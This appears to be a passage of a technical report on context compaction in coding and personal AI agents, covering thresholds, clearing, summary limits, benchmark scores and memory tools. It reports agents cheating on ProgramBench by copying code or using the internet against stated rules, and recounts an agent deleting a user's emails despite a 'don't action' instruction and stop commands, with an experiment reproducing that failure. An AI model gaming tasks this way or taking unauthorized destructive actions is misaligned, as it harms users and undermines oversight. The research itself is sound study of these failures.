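Claude Code also reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file, but not the instruction files in subfolders or rules that apply only to certain paths. Those enter the conversation when the agent opens a matching file, so the model summarizes them along with everything else. A rule about the customer table would therefore be safest in the main file, because a rule in the database folder's file could be missing after a compaction until the agent opens a file in that folder again.

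### How many compactions a project needs

Suppose the work adds N tokens to the context in total, compaction starts at T tokens, and the rebuilt window contains s tokens. The first compaction happens after T tokens of work. Each later one needs only T − s more, because the window already contains s tokens at the start. For N of at least T, the number of compactions is

1 + ⌊(N − T) / (T − s)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A project of 2 million tokens with s = 10,000 needs 13 compactions at a threshold of 160,000 and five at 380,000.

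The value of s should include everything in the rebuilt window. If recent messages and files raise s from 10,000 to 40,000 tokens, the project with the lower threshold needs 16 compactions instead of 13. Keeping more material alongside the summary protects it, but the model then has to summarize the rest more often.

A higher threshold triggers compaction less often, so there are fewer chances to lose information, but the average call is longer. If the window grows steadily between compactions, an average call contains about 85,000 tokens at the lower threshold and 195,000 at the higher one. The extra tokens raise the average cost of each step and increase the risk of context rot.

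Default thresholds vary widely and change often. For Claude Code models with a million-token window, Unblocked's *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a software vendor's guide, puts the trigger at about 967,000 tokens. Users can lower it with a command. Inspect, the testing harness of the UK's AI Security Institute, has a default of 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. The last column applies the formula to 2 million tokens of work, with s = 10,000:

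| System | Default trigger | Date of the figure | Compactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, automatic | 150,000 tokens (minimum 50,000) | Spring 2026 | 14 |
| Codex, depending on the model | 180,000 or 244,000 tokens | December 2025 | 11 or 8 |
| Inspect, with a 200,000-token window | 180,000 tokens | Undated | 11 |
| Claude Code, with a million-token window | About 967,000 tokens | July 2026 | 2 |

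Anthropic has since moved away from recommending fixed thresholds. Its *Compaction overview* recommends compaction on demand wherever it is available. With this method, the developer's program decides when to request a summary and can keep the latest turns word for word.

Most coding sessions end before any of this matters. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* analyses 8,058 recordings from a public collection and finds at least one compaction in 8.8% of them:

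| | Claude | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sessions | 5,319 | 2,739 |
| Sessions with a compaction | 4.4% | 17.4% |
| Average number in those sessions | 2.28 | 4.16 |
| 99th percentile in those sessions | 12 | 37 |
| Compactions that followed a tool result | 67.0% | 82.5% |

The recordings don't label compactions, so TraceLab infers them from the size of the input. It counts a drop of at least 64,000 tokens from near the session's maximum as a compaction if the context doesn't quickly grow back. This method misses smaller compactions and can't distinguish a summary from the deletion of many tool outputs. The reason for the gap between the two products is also unclear from the data. It could be different thresholds or different kinds of work.

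Compaction is rare in the average session but frequent in the longest ones. Most compactions came right after a tool result, while the agent was in the middle of a task, rather than right after a user message.

### Clearing tool results

Summarizing is a wasteful way to make room when most of the window consists of files the agent can open again. Tool-result clearing instead deletes old tool outputs and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. In the version described in Anthropic's *Context editing*, the API removes the oldest results first and replaces each with a short placeholder. By default, it keeps the record of each call, so the model can see which files it has read and open them again. In March 2026, the default was to start clearing at 100,000 tokens and keep the three most recent results.

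Clearing doesn't require a model to write anything, but it loses some of the discount that providers give on text they have already processed. The discount applies only up to the first change in the prompt, so deleting an old result means the provider has to process everything after it again. Developers can therefore set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time. OpenCode similarly protects the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and deletes older output only if that frees more than 20,000 tokens.

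Isabella He compared clearing and compaction on the ageing review, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent reads the eight documents, of about 41,000 tokens each, in two batches of four, with a note after each batch. She set clearing to start at 30,000 tokens and keep four results, and compaction to start at 180,000 tokens. The context grew as follows, in tokens:

| Point in the run | No management | Clearing | Compaction |
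|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 1,058 | 1,058 | 1,129 |
| After four documents | 166,043 | 166,043 | 166,103 |
| After the first note | 168,242 | 169,211 | 169,164 |
| After all eight documents | 332,821 | 169,174 | 5,635 |
| Last call | 335,279 | 173,137 | 5,829 |

Clearing roughly halved the final context but never brought it near the 30,000-token trigger, because the four protected documents alone took up about 165,000 tokens. The clearing run needed seven calls instead of five, so the model processed about 1.02 million input tokens in total, slightly more than without any management. The compaction run processed roughly 690,000, about half of them in the call that wrote the summary.

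He searched the 2,783-token summary for six details from the documents. The three that were central to the task all appeared to be there: the 18-day median lifespan of the worm *C. elegans*, the killifish's status as the shortest-lived vertebrate in ageing research, and the share of human disease genes with a counterpart in fruit flies (60%). The other three, all numbers from the appendix tables, were missing. One was a value of 0.72 for the ageing of liver tissue under a restricted diet.

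The test is crude because it only looks for strings of characters. A search for "60" would also succeed if the summary gave the fruit fly's lifespan of 60 to 80 days. Still, the summary clearly kept what the agent had been working on and dropped what it had only read. It also recorded that the agent had read the second batch but not yet written the note, which an agent needs to know to resume.

In another run, He turned on both methods and a memory tool. Clearing removed two documents, about 82,000 tokens, which was not enough, so compaction then summarized the rest. These are single runs, and He compared window sizes but not the quality of the finished reviews.

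### What no short summary can preserve

Better prompts and better models can improve a summary, but only up to a limit, which Tirmazi and colleagues work out mathematically. They treat the agent's history X as a set of items, such as error messages, decisions and instructions. The compaction method must shrink X to a budget of B bits before it knows the next question, q. They model this as two games:

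- In the selection game, the method keeps some of the items unchanged, and their total size may not exceed B. Deleting old messages or tool results works this way.
- In the generation game, a condenser turns the history into any message Cond(X) of at most B bits. An interpreter then answers from the message and the question alone, giving Int(Cond(X), q). For a written summary, the condenser is the call that writes it and the interpreter is the later call that reads it.

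The generation game matches an established problem in computer science called one-way communication. Alice knows X and sends Bob a single message. Bob knows q and must answer without asking Alice anything. The main theorem states that the smallest budget with an expected error of at most ε is the same in both:

minimum B = R→_ε(Π),

where Π is the communication problem for the given history and questions, and R→_ε is the length of the shortest message that suffices. The proof is brief, because Alice does the condenser's job and Bob the interpreter's. The value of the theorem is that decades of results about Alice and Bob now apply to summaries.

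Some information can't be shortened without loss. Suppose a program may use any combination of four software packages. There are 16 possible combinations but only 15 different messages of up to three bits, counting the empty one, so two combinations must share a message. They differ in at least one package, and if the user asks about that package, even a highly capable model relying only on the message will give the wrong answer for one of them.

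The same reasoning applies to a real security check. Suppose an agent records the N packages that a project uses, and after a compaction the user asks whether any of them is on a list of vulnerable packages. If that list could name any of U possible packages, the summary must identify the N packages exactly, which takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits. This is roughly 2,500 bits for 200 packages out of about a million, and nearly twice as much for 400. In general, the summary can't be much shorter than a copy of the project's package list.

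Accepting a few errors helps less than one might expect, because they add up over many checks. A Bloom filter is a compact table that never misses a recorded item but sometimes reports one that wasn't recorded. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per package, checking 100 packages that aren't in the table gives at least one false alarm 63% of the time.

A free-form summary can need far fewer bits than one made by copying selected items. If an agent must remember which of 1,024 known items are present, it can use one bit per item, for a total of 1,024 bits. Copying the items can take up to 10,240 bits. But the theorem covers only the information a summary must contain, not whether a language model can write or read such a code. It also applies only to a single compaction and to questions chosen without seeing the summary.

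Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a real system comes to the limit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's API compact it. They explained in the prompt that they would later ask only whether a given address was on the list. Half of the 200 questions concerned addresses on the list, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. After compaction, the model was wrong on 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions in three runs, compared with 2% when the whole list was still in the window.

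The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. A Bloom filter of that size would get about a third of the questions wrong, and even a perfect scheme would get about a quarter wrong. The model had instead described the list in general terms, mentioning its many fake PayPal pages and its sites about hockey. This is an extreme task for a summary, and the result covers only one model and one kind of question, but it fits the pattern in He's run, where the general facts survived without the table entries.

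Compaction can also be harmless. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), an agent searching for a mathematician already had a strong candidate when compaction occurred. It reached the correct answer with summaries from two different models. The agent had little to remember and no open question that a summary could misdescribe.

### Variants and the weaknesses they address

The limit applies only if the agent has to answer from the summary alone. The summary can leave out anything the agent can look up, such as the list in the project's package file. If the harness also saves the full transcript to disk and gives the agent its path, the agent can search the conversation for an old error message or the user's exact words.

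Claude Code applies the idea even before compaction. According to *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, it saves tool results of more than 50,000 characters to a file by default and puts only the file's path and a preview of about two kilobytes in the context window. The agent still has to notice when something is missing. If a summary omits the rule about the customer table, the agent has no reason to search the transcript for it.

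Compaction can run in parallel so that the agent doesn't have to wait for the summary. *Session memory compaction* (Shamon, 2026) describes a background thread that prepares the summary before the context window is full. Anthropic's on-demand compaction has a similar option, in which the agent keeps working and the program swaps in the summary when it arrives. The summary can't cover the steps the agent took in the meantime, so the program must keep those turns word for word.

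In ordinary compaction, nobody checks the summary before the old conversation is removed from the context window. The Slipstream method checks a summary against the steps the agent takes next. For example, if the agent's next command uses a port number that isn't in the summary, the summary has left out something the agent needed. This check is better at catching missing facts that matter soon. If the summary omits a prohibition that becomes relevant only fifty steps later, the steps used for the check might not reveal the omission.

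In structured eviction, the harness sorts the conversation by type of content and removes the most replaceable material first, whereas a plain summary treats the whole conversation as one text. Claude Code does a version of this when it shortens large tool outputs before resorting to a summary. The Claude API also lets developers clear the model's old reasoning separately from tool results. The rules are predictable and need little computation, but they go by the type of content and not its importance, so they may remove a line in an old test log that is the only record of why a fix failed.

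A token threshold can also trigger compaction at a bad time, such as when an agent is halfway through tracking down a bug and its half-tested ideas are hardest to summarize. badlogic cites users who saw Claude Code lose track of a task after compaction partway through it. The developer's program can instead trigger compaction at a natural break. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that compacts after every few tickets. The coding agent Amp had no automatic compaction in December 2025. Its users instead named a goal for the next task, and a second model extracted the relevant information for a new conversation.

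SelfCompact, a method from June 2026, lets the model decide when to compact its context. This is useful when the model can recognize the end of a subtask but the harness can't. The model may still choose badly, as the agents with context anxiety did when they wrapped up their work too early. The harness also needs a fixed threshold, because a model that keeps postponing the summary will eventually run out of room to write one.

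## What compaction does to results and to instructions

Researchers have to follow an agent's work after compaction to find out whether the details missing from the summary matter. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues did this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), testing four commercial models on tasks that take hours. They ran every model in the same harness, OpenCode, and changed only when and how it compacted the context.

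### Scores at different thresholds

The tasks came from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Tasks used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Write the code to reproduce a machine-learning paper | 3 papers | Weighted share of requirements met, according to a model acting as judge |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy the agent can run but not read | 2 programs | Share of tests passed |
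| PostTrainBench | Train a small language model for a given test within ten hours | 6 combinations of model and test | The trained model's result on that test |

Each model attempted every task twice per setting, so a PaperBench score rests on only six runs. The team set the compaction threshold at values from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed the average number of compactions per run considerably:

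| Threshold (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 1.0 |
| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4 went through 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest, and the extra compactions did not visibly lower its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a window of the same size, but it reached the threshold so rarely that its scores are weak evidence about compaction.

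GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often. It scored about 0.60 with compaction thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score stayed about the same. The PostTrainBench results varied too much from run to run to show an effect for any model.

The number of compactions doesn't explain the difference between the models. GPT-5.4 lost nothing even in runs with 16 or more, while GPT-5.3-Codex began to decline at about eight. Newer models may write better summaries and resume the task more easily afterwards. Models with larger context windows may also have had more training on work that continues from a summary. Salle and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

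The flat scores cover only thresholds equivalent to 16 to 38% of a million-token window, not compaction close to the limit, which is where Claude Code triggers it by default. They also leave out runs that ended without a valid submission, and the team repeated runs until it had enough valid ones.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. In all three, the goal never changes, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress stays on disk. An agent that loses its history can recover most of what it needs by reading its files, which is why Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks compaction-friendly.

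### No strategy beat a plain summary

At the 160,000-token threshold, the team compared ordinary self-summarization with four variants. The harness cleared old tool outputs before resorting to a summary, saved the full transcript to disk, removed the model's earlier reasoning before the summary, or had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write it. On PaperBench the results were as follows:

| Strategy | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
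|---|---|---|---|
| Self-summarization | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Clearing old tool outputs | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Saving the transcript to disk | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
| Removing earlier reasoning | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Within the margin of error | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No variant beat self-summarization by more than the margin of error on any benchmark. Using the smaller model to save money lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 20 points and GPT-5.4's by 16, but didn't measurably lower Opus 4.6's. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which may help, but one pair isn't enough to establish that. A cheaper summarizer that works well with one model may not work well with another.

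The 14-point drop for GPT-5.3-Codex with a saved transcript is odd, because that variant only gives the agent an extra file. The agent may have wasted effort on the file, but with six runs per setting, chance is at least as likely an explanation. The other drops in the table could also be due to chance, although the two with the smaller summarizer are consistent with each other.

The result for clearing tool outputs fits earlier work. Salle and colleagues recount that in 2025, Lindenbauer and colleagues compared summaries with masking, which clears tool outputs based on their age. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of SWE-bench tasks, agents using masking solved as many tasks as agents using summaries, and cost less to run. Those runs were much shorter, and both methods kept the original task prompt in the context window, so neither could lose the user's initial rules.

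### Repeated and failed actions after a compaction

Even when an agent can look everything up again, compaction can disturb its work. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, showed this in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications. The applications keep their data, so an agent can repeat any query whose answer has dropped out of its context. The team ran MiniMax-M3 twice on each of 168 tasks, with a context limit of 4,096 tokens in the compressed conditions:

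| Context | Average success | Solved in both runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% |
| Most recent text only | 63.7% | 53.0% | 74.4% |
| Summary, prompt from the OpenClaw agent | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| Summary, optimized prompt | 77.1% | 67.3% | 86.9% |

With OpenClaw's summary prompt, the agent solved fewer tasks and was less consistent. The gap between tasks solved in at least one of two runs and tasks solved in both widened from 17 points to 24. The agent became unreliable on some tasks it had solved consistently before, which a single run per task would not reveal.

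To see what went wrong, the team returned to 590 compactions in other runs and restored the state of the applications at each one. The agent then continued for up to five actions, with either the recent history intact or the summary in its place. With the summary, about 11 more actions per 100 failed on the first step, and the agent repeated more of its earlier calls over the following steps.

The agent also often failed to stop when it had finished a task. The team sampled its next action at the last decision of a task, under a context limit of about 2,000 tokens. The agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history, and 77.2% when the harness kept only the most recent text. A summary can list what has happened without making clear how far the task has progressed, whereas the last few actions and their results show this directly. Coding harnesses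 that keep recent messages alongside the summary may avoid part of the problem.

The limit of 4,096 tokens is about a fortieth of the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues used. An agent with so little space compacts its context every few steps, so the size of its losses is a poor guide to how much a coding agent with a large window would lose. The coding agent could still repeat actions and have actions fail after each compaction, which would slow it down but hardly affect its benchmark score.

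### Better prompts and training

The optimized prompt in the last row of the table came from a procedure called TRACE, which leaves the models unchanged and rewrites only the instructions for the summary. It works in four steps:

1. At each of 12 compactions, the compressor writes three alternative summaries.
2. The agent continues from each one, and a program counts how many more failed or repeated actions follow than with the uncompressed context.
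3. A model sees the best and worst summary from each compaction, without the actions that followed, and proposes five new prompts.
4. The team keeps the prompt with which the agent solves the most development tasks twice in a row.

The resulting prompt recovered some of the performance that MiniMax-M3 had lost. For Kimi K2.7 Code, it raised average success from 46.1% with OpenClaw's prompt to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% that the model reached with its full history. A gain this large suggests that OpenClaw's prompt suited Kimi badly, at least with such a small context window.

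Developers can also train a model to work with compaction. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. Their agents compacted the context during training, and each summary received the same reward as the run it belonged to. The open model GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.8% of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified before this training and 66.4% after it, with compaction available both times. Ordinary reinforcement learning without compaction brought it to 62.5% in the same test, so about four of the 6.6 points came from practice with summaries.

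A reward for the whole run doesn't show which summary was at fault when the run fails. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, therefore added a penalty for summaries that change what the agent does next. For each token the agent writes after a compaction, the penalty measures

D = KL(π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history)),

where π gives the model's probabilities for the next token and KL is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. If the agent would have continued in exactly the same way with its full history, D is zero. Training also pushes the agent's later actions toward those it would have chosen with the full history. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model Qwen3.5-4B reached 51.1% with a 32,000-token window, up from 46.8% when it trained on task success alone. This closed about half the gap to the 55.5% that it reached after training with a 128,000-token window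 and no compaction.

Neither training study measured whether constraints survive compaction. Rewarding task completion does not train the model to keep a prohibition unless the grader checks it. RECAP's penalty would reflect a missing prohibition only if the omission affected what the agent did before the next compaction.

### How rules disappear from summaries

ProgramBench made it possible to track specific constraints through a run. Its task prompt states three rules against cheating once, at the start: the agent must not copy the original program's source code or binary, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. After a compaction, the agent has only the rules that the summary restates.

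Salle and colleagues had a model check every summary for the three rules, and a person who labelled 110 of the summaries independently agreed with it closely. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. The models dropped rules even though OpenCode's summary prompt asks for constraints. They differed greatly in how often they did so:

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
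|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The simplest model of this process treats every summary as an independent risk. The first summary kept 2.08 of three rules, or 69%. If each later one also kept 69% of whatever remained, the share left after n compactions would be 0.69^n. The actual losses were much slower:

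| Compaction | Rules missing (of 3) | Share left | Share left under the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | Under 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | Under 0.01% |

For 36% of the rules to remain after the tenth compaction, the nine summaries after the first would each have to keep about 93% of the rules still left. One likely reason for the high rate is that the first summary puts the surviving rules in a short list, which is easier for the model to copy into the next summary than a line or two in a long history.

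The figures also combine three models, and when some models keep more rules than others, the average falls more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Suppose half the runs use a model whose summaries each keep 95% of the remaining rules, and half use one whose summaries keep 43%. On average, 69% of the rules remain after the first compaction. After ten, 30% remain, nearly all of them in the first model's runs.

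Combining the models also has an effect in the opposite direction. The GPT models compact more often than Opus 4.6 at low thresholds, so they probably supply most of the summaries from the tenth compaction onward. Because they also drop more rules, the average loss would rise along the run even if no single model got worse. This can't fully explain the rise, because if each model's summaries had lacked the same number of rules throughout, and each model had supplied equally many runs, the average at the first compaction would have been 1.67, not 0.92. Rules do disappear during a run, but the combined curve is a poor guide to how quickly this happens in any one model.

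### What summaries drop in real coding sessions

ProgramBench has no user who adds instructions during a session, so Salle and colleagues studied such instructions in SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between people and coding agents. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction, extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and checked whether the next summary conveyed each one. Their definition of a constraint was broader than the one used here because it included requirements for the product itself.

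The summaries preserved 81% of the constraints. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a request for a certain button, but 35.9% of process instructions, which concern how the agent should work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which limit what it may change. A stricter second judge, a model from a different company, put the overall loss at 24.5% and also found that feature requirements were dropped less often than the other two kinds.

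A feature requirement often leaves traces in the code, and the agent needs it to continue. Neither is true of an instruction to leave the web shop's customer table alone. The exact percentages are uncertain because the categories are small, with 39 process instructions in total. The percentages also describe a single compaction, and a long session may have many.

### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

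A missing rule does no damage if the agent would have obeyed it anyway. In the main text of their paper, Salle and colleagues write that cheating on ProgramBench began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not have started it. Their own breakdown by model supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Runs with a violation | First violation before any compaction | After a summary that had dropped the rule | After a summary that had kept it | Unclear |
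|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Opus 4.6 typically broke a rule within the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400, while the full prompt was still in its context. The GPT models mostly broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. But their summaries lacked most of the rules most of the time, so violations at random moments would usually have followed such a summary too. The timing therefore doesn't prove that losing the rule caused the violation.

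A fairer comparison covers the period between one compaction and the next, in runs with no violations before the first compaction. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases in which the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 in which the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), against 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more frequent for dropped rules in both sources, but either difference could easily be due to chance. These two sources provide too little evidence to show that lost rules cause violations, or to rule it out.

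Scores stayed flat as compactions accumulated when only passed tests counted, but they fell when the team gave a zero to every run that broke a rule. With that penalty, runs without a compaction were 0.03 below the average for their task, and runs with 32 or more were 0.28 below it. Agents also have more opportunities to cheat in long runs, so compaction may not have caused the decline.

### Why another study found that only 17% survive

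In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied constraints that remain in force for later turns, such as a rule to draft emails but never send them. On average, only 17% survived a single compaction, compared with 69% of the ProgramBench rules and 81% of the constraints in SWE-chat.

In the main experiment, the team inserted one of 15 such constraints into the first user message of a history about 100,000 tokens long, compacted the history once, and checked whether the constraint was still there. The histories were ordinary chats, tool-using agent runs and web research. The 17% is an average over eight compaction methods and all three kinds of history, and the methods differ enormously:

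| Method | Chats | Agent runs | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 3.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 1.3% | 18.5% | 8.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0% | 36.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 28.3% | 53.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 6.7% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints, unlike Anthropic's default. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the constraints on average, even with longer histories of 220,000 tokens. The four combinations of an open model and a prompt kept about 9%. Two methods that write no summary kept almost none, which lowers the average further. Much of the difference from Salle and colleagues' results therefore comes from weaker models and cruder methods.

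The histories were also harder because the team joined an average of 128 separate conversations to reach 100,000 tokens of chat, so the constraint came at the start of a long, mostly unrelated text. The ProgramBench rules, by contrast, are part of the task that the summary describes. The SWE-chat figure includes feature requirements, which summaries usually keep and which Wang and colleagues left out. The SWE-chat summaries kept about 64% of process instructions and scope exclusions.

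Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports, using the coding runs that resolved those reports. No method in that test kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, so the artificial histories don't fully explain the low retention. The test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

Tests of behaviour after compaction showed a clearer effect than the violations in ProgramBench. In one test, an agent received a request that would tempt it to break the constraint, such as emailing a colleague when the user had allowed only drafts. After compaction, the agent complied with the constraint in 31.8% of cases, barely more than the 27.8% when no constraint had been stated. When the constraint was placed after the summary, it complied in 99.7%. With the uncompacted history it complied in only 73.4%, so some of the failure comes from the length of the context rather than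 the summary.

### The inbox incident

A case of this kind became widely known in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails. Yue sent two different commands to stop it, but neither worked, so she ran to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

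Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Summer Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox and called it a "rookie mistake" to then use it on her real one. The real inbox was large enough to fill the context window, and Yue explained that the agent lost the instruction during compaction (AI Incident Database, *Summer Yue*).

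The deletion and the wording of the instruction are well documented. The explanation of the cause comes from Yue's own account, and reports differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete them.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether compaction can produce such a failure. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and instructed it not to act until told to. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's compaction prompt, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to resume. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

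The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%), and in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the instruction survived. The experiment involved one model and one task, and the sessions used only 20 random starting points with five continuation messages each. Still, the result makes Yue's explanation plausible and shows the danger of a summary that turns "suggest deletions" into "delete".

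### Remedies that researchers have measured

How users state a rule can make it somewhat more likely to survive compaction, but does not make retention reliable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries more often kept constraints that the user had marked as important. They also tended to keep constraints stated shortly before compaction, although this did not hold for some methods in agent runs. Repeating a constraint helped up to about ten statements, and there was no further gain after about 30.

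Changes to the harness had larger effects. The team tried an added instruction that told the summarizer to preserve every lasting constraint, and a separate list of constraints that the summarizer never touches. They also tested what happens when the user repeats the rule in the first message after compaction:

| Remedy | What the test measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User restates the rule after compaction | Inbox sessions with unauthorized deletions | 30% | 13% |
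| Added instruction, gpt-oss-120b | Constraints kept in chats | 1.3% | 24.8% |
| Added instruction, Qwen3-30B | Constraints kept in chats | 3.3% | 37.6% |
| Separate list | Constraints kept in chats | 1.1% | 90.3% |
| Separate list | Constraints kept in agent runs | 11.6% | 93.7% |

The separate list works as follows:

1. After every user message, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B in the experiment) checks whether the message contains an instruction meant to last.
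2. If it does, the model adds a one-sentence version to the list, unless the list already has it.
3. At each compaction, the harness writes the summary as usual and places the whole list after it.

The small model reads each message when it arrives, so it doesn't have to find one sentence in 100,000 tokens of history. The summarizer never rewrites the list, so later compactions can't degrade it. With the list, agents chose the permitted action in 93 to 96% of multiple-choice tests, up from about 54%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Reloading a project's main instruction file after a compaction, as Claude Code does, protects rules in the same way, but only those someone put in the file.

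The list was least complete for constraints on actions, capturing 88% of them. These constraints include the prohibitions that matter most when an agent can delete things. The small model looks only at the user's messages, so it would miss a rule the agent had read in a project document. The procedure also adds rules without removing any. If the owner of the web shop later allowed changes to the customer table, the old prohibition would stay on the list, and the agent would see it again after every compaction.

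## Memory tools that let the model keep its own files

The summarizer can't alter or remove the files a model keeps with a memory tool, just as it can't alter or remove the separate list of constraints. The model mostly decides for itself which files to create and what to put in them, whereas the harness's instructions determine this for progress files.

### Six commands and one instruction

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of documentation for developers, describes a tool with six commands, which all work on a directory called /memories:

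| Command | What it does | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| view | Lists a directory or shows a file with line numbers | Cuts off long files after 16,000 characters unless the model asks for certain lines |
| create | Writes a new file | Returns an error if the file exists, though developers may allow overwriting |
| str_replace | Replaces or deletes a passage | The old passage must occur exactly once |
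| insert | Adds text after a given line | The line must exist |
| delete | Removes a file, or a directory and everything in it | Can't remove /memories itself |
| rename | Renames or moves a file or directory | Can't overwrite another file |

The model can't carry out these commands. It only sends a request, such as this one from the web shop's agent:

```json
{
  "command": "create",
  "path": "/memories/migration_rules.md",
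  "file_text": "Never change the customer table (user, session 1).\nBulk import corrupts dates. Import row by row."
}
```

The developer's application writes the file and returns a line of text that confirms the action or explains the error. The application maps the path /memories to real storage, such as a folder for each user or database entries. A later session can therefore read the notes only if the application offers the tool again and connects it to the same storage.

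The application must also enforce the restrictions. A path such as /memories/../secrets could lead outside the directory, so Anthropic tells developers to check every path. It also advises them to limit file sizes and delete files that haven't been opened for a long time. Deleting old files works better for facts than for prohibitions, because a rule about the customer table might go unread for months before it matters.

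None of the commands searches the text of the files. Viewing a directory returns only paths and sizes, so the model has to choose which files to open by their names. It will probably find a rule in migration_rules.md, but it could easily miss the same rule at the end of notes_3.md. No command restores an earlier version of a file either, so when the model replaces a line, the old one is lost unless the application keeps copies.

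When a developer includes the memory tool, Anthropic's API adds a short instruction to the system prompt. It tells the model to view its memory directory "BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE" and to record its status, progress and thoughts as it works. It also tells the model to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION", because the context window might be reset at any moment and unrecorded progress would be lost. This encourages the model to write notes along the way rather than at the end, when compaction may already have removed the details.

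The instruction doesn't cover constraints, so the model might not save the rule about the customer table unless the developer asks it to record them. Developers can also add other instructions, such as limiting the notes to one topic. For software projects, Anthropic recommends creating a progress log and a feature checklist in the directory during the first session, which is the same method as keeping progress files but with a different storage location.

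### Two sessions, call by call

Isabella He tested the tool with the ageing-research agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first session, the agent had to compare four organisms and save its findings to memory. In the second, it had to compare all eight, using its memory for the first four and reading the documents for the rest. The second session ran twice, once with the first session's notes and once with an empty directory.

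The first session took eight calls to the model. The agent viewed the empty directory, searched for documents over three calls and then requested the four it needed, which raised the context from 3,296 tokens to 168,218. It then created aging_model_organisms_comparison.md, a file of about 3,000 tokens. The file began with a list of the documents the agent had read and a line marking the work on them as complete, followed by notes on each organism. In the last two calls, the agent recorded a brief finding with a tool that kept it only for that session, then gave its answer.

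The two versions of the second session went as follows. The token figures show the size of the context at each call:

| Call | With the first session's notes | Tokens | With an empty directory | Tokens |
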